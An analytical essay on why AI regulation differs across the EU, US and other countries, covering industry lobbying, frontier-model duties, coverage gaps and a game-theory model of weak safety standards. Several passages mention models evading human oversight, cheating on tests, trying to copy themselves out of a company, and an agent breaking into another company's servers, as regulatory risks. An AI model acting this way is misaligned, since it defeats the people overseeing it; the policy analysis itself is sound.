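The US has a larger life-sciences industry than the EU. It has no AI Act, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI under the laws it already had. American device makers have the single regulatory route that MedTech Europe asked for. They bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. In 2016 Congress also exempted some software from FDA regulation, including tools that recommend treatments to doctors who can check the reasoning themselves.

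The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in drug development covers AI that produces evidence about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It leaves out drug discovery, much as the AI Act does, so American and European drug makers are in a similar position.

European device makers have a harder time with AI rules than American ones, and their lobbying shows that they know it. They should have an easier time if dominant industries got the AI rules they wanted and Europe's were the life sciences. The comparison is imperfect because MedTech Europe and EFPIA also represent large American companies, which sell in both markets and want the simpler regulatory route in each. That is another problem for the claim that a region's dominant industries get the rules they want, since the industry lobbying in Brussels is only partly European.

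### Did drug approval shape the rules for frontier models?

New medicines and most medical devices need outside approval before sale. Frontier AI developers need no such approval in Europe or America. Even under the strictest duties in the EU AI Act, the developer runs the tests, judges the results and releases the model, and the AI Office steps in afterwards if it objects. The Act's term for part of this work, "adversarial testing", comes from computer security, not medicine.

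People have proposed the drug model for AI. The lawyer Andrew Tutt called for an FDA for algorithms in 2017, and Sam Altman suggested licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA who helped write the standard for proving capture, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in 2024. They thought a simple copy would fit badly because the product is hard to define, the harms are poorly understood, and the damage can spread well beyond the user. None of these people spoke for drug makers, who have no obvious reason to want their own approval system extended to software companies.

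The Senate's draft power to block unsafe models is the closest any frontier proposal comes to drug approval, but it followed a scare about hacking. The life sciences had a small influence on frontier rules through an AI company. Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its policy on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter precautions for worse germs. California now requires large developers to publish policies of this general kind.

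## Do other countries' rules follow their industries?

The EU and the US differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show whether industry explains the gap between their AI laws. A wider sample is a better test because some countries have similar industries but different rules, and others have almost no AI developers to protect.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 mapping leaves out the US and China because those countries host the frontier developers. The researchers wanted cases from nine regions and in languages their team could mostly read. They then checked how varied the countries were with a score combining factors such as economic weight, computing resources and diplomatic reach. Kenya scored lowest and France highest. The researchers warn that the sample isn't representative.

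The researchers searched for official documents published by 30 July 2026, leaving out defence and national security. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a subset of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with a risk specific to such models. These 101 documents contain 382 provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. The researchers also recorded each subject on which a full search found nothing. An AI model, Claude, helped with about 80% of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

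Eleven of the twenty cover all four subjects in some form. But only 85 of the 382 provisions are binding, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Bans more often concern what people do with AI (90 provisions) than what a model can do (24).

The places differ most in legal form. South Korea has a single AI statute, while the UK and Australia rely on many guidelines. Taiwan has binding rules only for particular sectors. Chile and Nigeria each have one unfinished bill, and South Africa has had nothing since it withdrew a draft policy in April.

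Schwab and colleagues count 144 bodies with a role in AI, and about four in five existed before they took it on. Financial supervisors are the clearest example. Five documents on finance contain 15 of the 55 recommendations that a regulator could enforce, because banks already answer to the supervisors who wrote the documents. This fits a modest version of the economic claim, since countries build regulators for the industries they have. But the rules usually add to the industry's duties rather than favour it.

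The researchers built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, as they admit, so the EU's full coverage owes something to the yardstick.

### Home developers and binding rules

If governments protect their own developers, places that have developers should have fewer binding rules. The table sorts the twenty places by whether a well-known company or laboratory there develops its own general-purpose models, and by whether Schwab and colleagues found any binding provision in force. The first grouping is rough because there is no agreed list of such developers.

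| | Some binding provisions | None of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known home developer | Canada, EU, India, South Korea, UK | France, Germany, Israel, Japan, UAE |
| Little or no home development | Australia, Brazil, Peru, Singapore, Taiwan | Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Switzerland |

Half of the places with developers have binding rules, and so do half of those without, so no pattern appears. Some entries are arguable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, Singapore and Switzerland have publicly funded models, and the UAE's only binding provisions come from a financial free zone in Dubai. France and Germany have no binding rules of their own because EU law already applies there. Reclassifying these cases changes the totals by one or two, which isn't enough to create a convincing pattern.

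Having a binding provision is also a weak test, since many such provisions cover matters like the use of AI in courts or faked election material. A stricter test is whether a law puts duties on a developer because of a property of the model, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Only the EU and South Korea have such a law, and both have home developers. Six other places with home developers have no such law.

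The best support for Stigler's theory comes from bills that haven't passed. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have no large developer, and all four have drafted bills that would require AI providers to assess risks, test their systems and report incidents. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that countries regulate less ambitiously as their AI industries grow, but say their data can't settle it. Brazil's bill has been in the legislature for more than three years. Experts told the researchers that universities and civil society, as well as companies, opposed Chile's bill, which closely follows the EU's law.

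*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), offers one explanation for why places with nothing to protect leave foreign developers alone. It compares governments by how much control the state has over AI and how concentrated power is among private companies. The EU combines strong state control with concentrated private power. China also has strong control, but over companies that serve the state's goals. Middle powers such as the UK, Canada and Japan face private power concentrated in foreign companies, which they doubt they can control. Strict rules on smaller firms at home could also put those firms further behind, so these governments prefer guidance and dialogue.

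Amazon and Microsoft supported the CERRE project, though its author alone is responsible for the views. The positions on the scales are judgements, not based on measurements. CERRE also describes private power in China as "dispersed" because the state can override it, an odd word for an economy with several giant technology companies. But the point about bargaining power fits the stalled bills well, since a developer would lose little by leaving Kenya.

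### The United Kingdom

Britain's economy is mostly services, and its governments often single out finance, life sciences and the creative industries as national strengths. Britain has no law on frontier models. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI within their sectors, and the AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding provisions, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on a model developer.

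Britain's leading industries have had some influence on its AI policy. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyber resilience, because banks are a target for AI-assisted hackers. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. The creative industries, including musicians, authors and publishers, campaigned against the idea, the House of Lords repeatedly held up a data bill over it, and ministers stopped calling it their preferred option. This influence has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

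Britain more likely lacks a frontier law because it depends on the goodwill of foreign developers, though the evidence for this is circumstantial. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but there was still no such law in November 2026. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute's work has relied on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a new model before release. Ministers may have feared that a law would lose them that cooperation, along with American investment. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* notes that the UK also joined the US in declining to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

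Stricter rules might benefit Britain's AI assurance industry, which tests AI systems and checks developers' claims about them. The committee thinks the UK could become a leading exporter of these services. The MPs also listed ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release.

The government's position changed in the autumn of 2026, after the summer's incidents. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, described the incidents and reported results from the institute's tests. The length of the cyber tasks that AI models could reliably complete in those tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

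In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the government would consider having serious AI incidents and near misses reported under the regime that a pending cyber security bill would create. A binding duty to report near misses would go further than anything Schwab and colleagues found, even in the EU. Britain's industries hadn't changed since the spring, so the incidents explain this shift much better than its industries do.

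### China

China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and several of its biggest online platforms. Unlike the other three countries examined here, it also has AI developers close to the frontier. According to the assessments cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, leading Chinese models were about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026.

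Chinese regulators have written a series of narrow rules instead of one general law. Between 2021 and 2023 they issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Since September 2025 services have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in hidden data. Regulators have since drafted rules on AI companions that cover emotional manipulation and the protection of children, according to Xiaotong Sun's comparison for the University of Turku.

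China's AI rules mostly concern what the public sees. The 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't apply to companies or laboratories, such as a car factory, that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The final version added this exemption three months after the April 2023 draft, and softened a requirement that generated content be true and accurate. Chinese companies and academics had criticised the draft, so rules can be weakened after complaints outside democracies too.

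China addresses frontier risk mainly in guidance rather than in law. A safety framework that a national standards committee published as guidance in September 2025 names loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. A trial guideline of April 2026 asks organisations working on AI to set up ethics committees and provides for expert review of high-risk work, including systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also calls for stronger risk assessment. CERRE judges that risk regulation is secondary in China's AI plans, which prioritise innovation and the spread of AI through the economy.

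The state's own priorities are the most likely explanation. CERRE follows Anu Bradford, who argues that economic growth and social stability are both central to the survival of China's leadership. The content rules serve stability, and the factory exemption serves growth. In the early 2020s the government also cracked down on the country's largest platforms, which suggests that they do not dictate policy. Industry and regulation match in China largely because the same government directs both. It has set national targets for AI since 2017, and in February 2026 its market regulator publicised penalties against businesses that set up fake DeepSeek websites.

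### South Korea

South Korea is the strongest evidence for the economic explanation outside Europe and the US. Its biggest export is semiconductors, and Samsung and SK hynix make much of the world's memory for AI chips. Naver, LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage develop their own language models, and the government has paid for computing power to help domestic teams compete.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act promotes the AI industry. It also sets rules for "high-impact" uses of AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. Other rules apply to the most powerful systems regardless of use, and require developers to identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

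The model-level part of South Korea's law covers a system only if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced technology, and its risks are severe enough. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and crossing it is enough to create a presumption of systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues chose their twenty places, including South Korea, because they estimated that no developer based there had reached 10^26 operations by July 2026. If they are right, South Korea's heaviest duties could apply only to foreign companies.

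Stigler would have expected this. But the US and California had already used the same figure, so Korean officials may have borrowed it. Only the drafting record could show whether domestic developers asked for it. The chip makers had little reason to care about the duties, though anything that speeds up the use of AI helps them sell memory.

The law is also lenient towards everyone. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, although in the summer of 2026 officials were consulting on one for the most powerful systems.

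Korea complicates one of the mapping's main findings, that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues list Article 30 of the Korean act among the binding evaluation provisions that apply to developers. Under Article 30, companies only have to make an effort to get high-impact AI certified in advance, which may be why the finding doesn't count it.

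### Japan

Japan's economy, like Germany's, depends on cars, machinery and industrial robots, and has a large drug industry. If makers of regulated products lead governments to write AI laws like the EU's, we would expect Japan to have one.

Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 that contains no penalties for companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* describes the act's tools as guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them legally binding. CERRE counts Japan among the middle powers that typically have no AI-specific legislation, but this is no longer accurate.

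Weak laws may still strongly affect what companies do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert cited guidance on the security of telecoms suppliers, which named no supplier although everyone knew which one it meant. The government also uses its purchasing power. Under a guideline of June 2026, suppliers of generative AI to the government must pass checks before release and again after a major update to the model, but these checks don't protect other buyers.

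Japan's long habit of governing by guidance explains the form of its AI rules better than its industries do. Its officials also want businesses to adopt AI faster. Japan's manufacturers may want AI lightly regulated because they buy it, but the same could be said of Germany's manufacturers. Manufacturing therefore doesn't explain why Japan's law has no penalties while Germany is covered by a detailed product-safety law.

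### What the public wants

Public opinion might explain differences between countries' rules that their industries can't. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Each national sample had at least 2,000 adults, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Respondents first said how far they agreed that AI needs regulation. They then compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at people's safety or at innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because the researchers assigned these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

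Overall, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over company rules, and for international over national ones, were only about a quarter as large. The countries compare as follows:

| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or companies? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
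| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| US | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

These results are strong evidence against the idea that EU and US laws differ because their citizens want different things. Americans want safety-first rules written by government about as much as Germans do, and general support for regulation was higher in the US. Germans answered after the AI Act had become law, so some may have felt less need for regulation because they already had it. But that can't explain why Americans, who also wanted regulation, have no comparable federal law.

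The survey points to one possible reason why governments don't follow the public more closely. People with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs prioritised safety over innovation less than others did, and lawmakers mostly come from this group. But this group also favoured government rules more strongly, so this is at most a partial explanation.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the dominant approaches to AI regulation differ from public preferences, with the EU's coming closest. They asked about three areas of use, but not about frontier models. People also give up nothing by stating a preference in a survey, and voters who want AI regulated may still choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration. The survey did not include Japan or South Korea, and it took place before the incidents of 2026, which have probably raised concern about safety.

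### Few cases, and copying between them

Twenty places are too few to separate the effects of industry from those of wealth, market size, legal tradition and relations with the US. Only two of them have duties that depend on a property of the model, so a single new law or repeal could change any pattern. Even a clear correlation would not show whether the industry or the rules came first.

Countries' AI laws aren't independent cases. Chile's bill follows the EU's, and Korea's threshold matches the American one. Counting each copy as a separate case would exaggerate how often a certain kind of economy produces a certain kind of law. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 that societies might share a custom because one had copied it from another.

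A country that relies on another's rules may also pass no law of its own. Switzerland has two of the world's largest drug companies but no AI statute. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed the lack of a statute to reliance on the EU law's reach abroad. It is therefore poor evidence of what Swiss drug makers wanted.

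## Which frontier-model risks are covered, and which are missed?

EU law imposes binding duties on frontier developers for all four risks considered here: help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. California's law leaves out manipulation and requires less on the other three. No US federal statute requires developers to address any of them. The larger gaps come from situations lawmakers hadn't planned for, such as when a developer uses a model for months before releasing it, or when anyone can download and alter a model.

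### The rules in force in December 2026

In the table, "binding" means that an authority can penalise a company for not complying, and "voluntary" means that companies have only agreed to cooperate.

| Risk | EU model-level duties | EU high-risk rules | US state frontier laws | US federal measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Binding (AI Act, Article 55) | Absent | Binding (SB 53) | Voluntary (testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) |
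| Cyberattack | Binding (Article 55) | Absent | Binding, but only for attacks without meaningful human oversight (SB 53) | Voluntary (sharing previews with the government; Joint Commitment) |
| Loss of control | Binding (Article 55) | Absent until December 2027 (Article 14, human oversight) | Binding (SB 53) | Voluntary (Joint Commitment) |
| Manipulation | Binding (Article 55) | Absent until December 2027 (Annex III, tools for influencing votes) | Absent | Absent |

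Article 55 refers only to "systemic risks", and the code of practice names the four risks. Article 55 also binds companies that refused to sign the code, such as Meta. The omnibus of July 2026 made such refusals easier by removing the Commission's power to give a code legal force across the EU, a power Nemitz and Oueslati had wanted it to use. According to the European Parliament's research service, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards do that, and by October the Commission had not asked for any on general-purpose models.

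Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, point out that the code requires signatories to let external evaluators test new models with systemic risk, unless a model is similarly safe to one that already complies. They also compare the AI Office's small staff with the roughly 250 people at the UK's AI Security Institute.

The column for high-risk rules is empty today because the omnibus postponed them. Even when they take effect, they will do little about these risks. Article 15, for example, will require high-risk systems to withstand hacking, but it won't prevent a model from helping hackers. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative practices has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that deceive people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, but doesn't require developers to test how persuasive a model is.

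California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate attacks that each did $2 million of damage would not count. The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably exclude an attack in which a gang directed the model step by step. According to a comparison of incident rules summarised by Schwab and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

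California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January, require developers to publish and follow safety plans, but neither sets a minimum standard for those plans (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to tell whether the EU and Californian rules change how companies manage risk.

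### One model, four uses

Suppose an American company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access to it in Europe. The model exceeds both the EU's and California's thresholds.

A German company builds the model into software that flags tumours on scans. Medical device law applies in full, and the AI Act's additional requirements start in August 2028. The developer has to give the German company technical information about the model, but the German company is responsible for the finished device. If the software misses a tumour, the patient can sue the company that sold it, and perhaps the hospital. For products sold after 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes the maker of a defective component liable, so the developer might have to pay as well.

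The same model steers a robot arm in a factory. In December 2026 the machine still falls under a 2006 safety directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027. The AI-specific requirements follow by August 2028. Under the European Union's omnibus, the AI would count as a safety component even if the manufacturer said it only made the arm faster, because an arm that swings the wrong way endangers people.

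The manufacturer is responsible for a defective machine, and the employer for an unsafe workplace. Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy such machines, and not fall on workers. Without the AI Act's automatic logs, an injured worker may struggle to prove what went wrong, although the new liability directive lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

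The developer uses the model in its own laboratory as an agent that writes training code and runs experiments. SB 53 is the main rule for this use because it requires the developer's published plan to cover catastrophic risks from internal use. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules apply. If the agent breaks into another company's servers, the developer is responsible as the operator under ordinary liability and computer-crime law. The lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident will test how well those laws work. Signatories to the EU code must also assign responsibility within the company for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

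Finally, the developer releases the model for anyone to download. Article 55 still applies to a model this large, and SB 53 requires a transparency report at release, but the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already made. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it has no duties under the model-level rules and is mainly subject to criminal law if they use the model to hurt people. The developer might also avoid product liability, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A court would have to decide whether a large company's free release was commercial.

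### Use inside the company before release

Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Some models may never reach the public, especially if they speed up AI research so much that a company doesn't want its competitors to have them.

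A model in internal use can be more dangerous than the same model after release. It may have access to the company's code, its training systems and the weights of other models. Staff sometimes use versions without the safety filters that customers get, and few outsiders can check what happens. Delaney and colleagues consider two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee who steals or misuses it. They recommend that companies report the means, motive and opportunity for each. For a misbehaving model, the means are its abilities, evidence of motive comes from tests that tempt it to cheat, and the opportunity depends on its permissions and how closely people monitor it.

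American state law is clearer than EU law on the internal use of models, though the EU's rules are stricter in general. California's SB 53 explicitly requires a large developer's plan to cover internal use and the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, but they have a lot of discretion over what it includes.

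Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU's Act covers internal deployment, and gives arguments on both sides. One argument for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include a company's own use. Another is that the Act can apply when a system's output is used in the EU. Against coverage, a developer could invoke either of the research exemptions that help drug makers, Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

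One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the legal text, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system that the developer sells or uses. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that helps train the company's next commercial model could well be essential in that sense. But the definition of own use covers only use in the EU, and most frontier developers do their research in California or London. That limit seems to me a more serious obstacle than either research exemption, at least for a model the company hasn't sold in Europe.

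The code of practice goes further than the Act for companies that sign it. It counts a signatory's internal use of a model as use, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and requires protection against models that try to copy themselves out of the company. But Torchio and Goodger point out that developers only have to send the AI Office their full report when they release the model, so the regulator may learn of a dangerous ability too late. They want developers to submit earlier interim reports. They also criticise the removal of whistleblower protection from the final draft, though the removal matters less because the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

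### Open weights, smaller models and agents

The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent can apply even when the provider did not intend that use. A provider breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals say those safeguards should account for open-source release and foreseeable attempts to bypass them. No EU rule on AI help with weapons is as specific, although the AI Office could ask for similar safeguards under Article 55.

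The Commission can place a model below the compute thresholds in the systemic-risk tier, but California has no such power. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, so a dangerous ability may reach smaller models a year or two after it appears in a frontier model. Most biological models fall outside both laws, whatever their abilities.

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses fits badly with agents that work across several sectors. From December 2027, Article 25 will treat someone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use as the system's provider. A small employer who tells a general assistant to sort job applications would then have to assess the assistant's training data and write its technical documentation, which only the developer could realistically do.

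The omnibus partly settles who supervises such an agent. It gives the AI Office exclusive authority over most AI systems built by the company or corporate group that made the underlying general-purpose model, including that group's own use of them. If another company builds the agent, national authorities supervise it. If a start-up's agent trades shares, emails customers and updates patient records, financial, consumer and health regulators would each see part of its behaviour, and the AI Office could examine only the underlying model.

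### Military and security uses

The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, and SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. These exclusions remove outside supervision of what armies and intelligence agencies do with frontier models. Model-level duties still apply to most frontier models, because a developer that also sells its model to civilians has to test it under Article 55. When a frontier model is used in classified work, the remaining limits are the government's own rules and whatever terms the developer negotiated, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

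Loss of control is probably the risk this affects most. A military agent may have access to weapons or hostile networks, and the people best placed to notice it misbehaving must keep it secret.

### Would sector rules be enough?

Many people would leave AI to the regulators who already oversee fields such as medicine, finance and transport. Harm mostly happens when somebody uses a model, and the same model is far riskier in medical screening than in a grammar checker. An authority that has spent decades assessing medical devices knows how much harm a missed diagnosis can do, and it can ask for clinical evidence that a model developer doesn't have.

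Tobey and Gillully, two lawyers at DLA Piper, question the Act's predictions of risk in an op-ed for the FII Institute, a Saudi-backed nonprofit. They point out that the Act treated chatbots outside the high-risk areas as fairly safe, yet those chatbots are now the subject of lawsuits over copyright and harm to users' mental health. They conclude that rules should require less procedure and be easier to change. They think the American approach, in which companies mostly face liability after deployment, holds back innovation less.

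Supporters of sector regulation have mixed evidence of economic cost. In a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies, nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches. Supporters also cite OpenEvidence, a medical AI company that withdrew from both markets. But the UK has no AI Act, so something else must explain part of this, and OpenEvidence may well have withdrawn because of medical rules, which these supporters prefer. Their argument about chatbots also counts against their position. Lawmakers failed to predict which uses would be dangerous, and a use-based law depends on such predictions much more than a duty to examine the model does.

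There is also a political case for sector rules. Schwab and colleagues discuss the writer Anton Leicht's argument that countries without frontier developers can't realistically constrain those developers and should focus on how people deploy AI. The EU's enforcement since August is the first real test of that argument.

Supporters of model-level rules reply that only the developer can remove some dangers. Schwab and colleagues point out, for example, that whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also cheaper if the developer does it than if a thousand companies building on the model each do it themselves. Some of the worst uses, such as making biological weapons, have no sector regulator because they are not part of any licensed industry.

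A model-level rule may also protect people in other countries through the Brussels effect, though Schwab and colleagues report that researchers disagree. Some think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the extra paperwork, while others think the code's safety measures change the model itself and so reach every market.

Of the four uses above, sector law handles the medical device well and should handle the robot arm by 2028. It does nothing about the laboratory agent or the downloaded model, where most of the frontier risks lie. Even for the device, sector regulators might need model-level rules, because they can't easily find out how someone else trained the model inside it.

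### How a weak standard can make products less safe

Regulating only the companies that adapt a model can also make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show mathematically in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that this can happen when the safety standard is weak.

Their model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and an adapter, which turns it into a product. Safety is a single number. The steps are as follows:

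1. The regulator announces minimum safety levels for the developer, the adapter, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The adapter raises the safety further, or leaves it as it is, and sells the product.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, because customers pay more for safer products. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each extra bit costs more than the last:

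- Developer's profit = developer's share × final safety − (safety the developer builds)²
- Adapter's profit = adapter's share × final safety − (safety the adapter adds)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until adding more would cost more than it earns, so each contributes half of its revenue share. With equal shares, each contributes 0.25, final safety is 0.50, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

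Now the regulator requires the adapter to reach at least 0.49 and asks nothing of the developer. This makes the final product slightly less safe, even though it already exceeded the standard. The developer now knows that the adapter must reach 0.49 however unsafe the original model is. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the adapter has to supply all 0.49, at a cost of 0.2401. The adapter's revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit, while the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245.

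A weaker standard can reduce safety more. At 0.38, the developer still gains by spending nothing, because it earns 0.19 instead of 0.1875, and final safety falls by nearly a quarter from its unregulated level of 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer no longer gains by spending nothing, so the standard has no effect. A standard of 0.50 or higher can't backfire.

In the researchers' own worked example, the companies also renegotiate their revenue shares after the rule appears. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the adapter makes no profit, and final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split that gives both companies some revenue, some weak standard for the adapter alone lowers safety. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the standard was just below the unregulated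 level and fell mainly on the adapter.

Setting standards for both companies works much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapter 1.0, the final product has a safety level of 1.0 and each company makes 0.25, more than without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so until the law required it. This may be an innocent explanation for why some companies ask for regulation.

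The result depends on several assumptions:

- Customers pay for safety, and both companies would invest in it without any regulation.
- There is one developer, so an adapter can't switch to a safer model.
- Everyone can measure safety, knows everyone else's costs, and complies with the rules.
- The adapter can make up for whatever safety work the developer skips.

These assumptions suit the tumour software fairly well, because a hospital wants accurate software and the adapter can improve accuracy with its own data. But a hospital doesn't pay extra for a model that refuses to design a pathogen, and the adapter can't remove the ability to design one from the original model, so the assumptions suit weapons help badly. In that case, a standard for adapters would be useless rather than harmful. Competition between developers might also weaken the effect, since a developer that skimped on safety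 could lose its customers.

The result comes from a model that hasn't been tested against real companies, so it shows what could happen but not how often. Medical device law probably demands more than the market would supply on its own, so it wouldn't backfire. Backfiring is more likely under light rules for ordinary business software, especially where the developer has most of the bargaining power.

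### What caused the gaps

Industry pressure best explains why California's and New York's laws contain no minimum standard, and why AI requirements for factory machines were left to separate, later rules. Torchio and Goodger suspect that industry weakened the EU code in the last few months of drafting, when whistleblower protection was dropped, but they don't trace that cut to a particular request.

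It is unclear whether the EU's rules cover internal use, mainly because they follow the template of product-safety law. That law applies once a company puts a product on the market, which makes sense for lifts because they rarely hurt the public before they are sold. California didn't start from product law, and its statute explicitly covers internal use, even though the developers who would have to comply had much more influence there. If industry pressure had caused the EU's gap, one would expect to find the same gap in California. The product-safety template also explains why general agents fit the EU's rules poorly, because the high-risk list depends on a system's intended purpose.

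Some gaps come from limits of legal power. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, a US state can't regulate the federal military, and the EU has little power over a model used only inside a laboratory in California. The gap on open weights is partly of this kind, because no authority can recall copies from computers all over the world. But lawmakers could impose stricter conditions before release, and the many companies that asked for open-source exemptions have an interest in preventing that.

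Security policy accounts for most of the military gap, since governments want to use these models without outside supervision. It also explains some of the uncertainty about federal measures in the US, where officials haven't published the framework for testing powerful models. Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret, but much weaker reasons to hide which risks the tests cover.

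The remaining gaps, including smaller models with dangerous abilities, exist because the problem is new, and nobody yet has a measure of dangerous ability that is as easy to apply before training ends as a count of computation. The lack of any American rule on manipulation is harder to classify. Researchers disagree about how much AI can change people's beliefs, which is a reason for caution, and a general limit on persuasive speech would also face First Amendment challenges. A duty to test for manipulation and publish the results would probably raise fewer constitutional problems, and California could add one to the plans it already requires.
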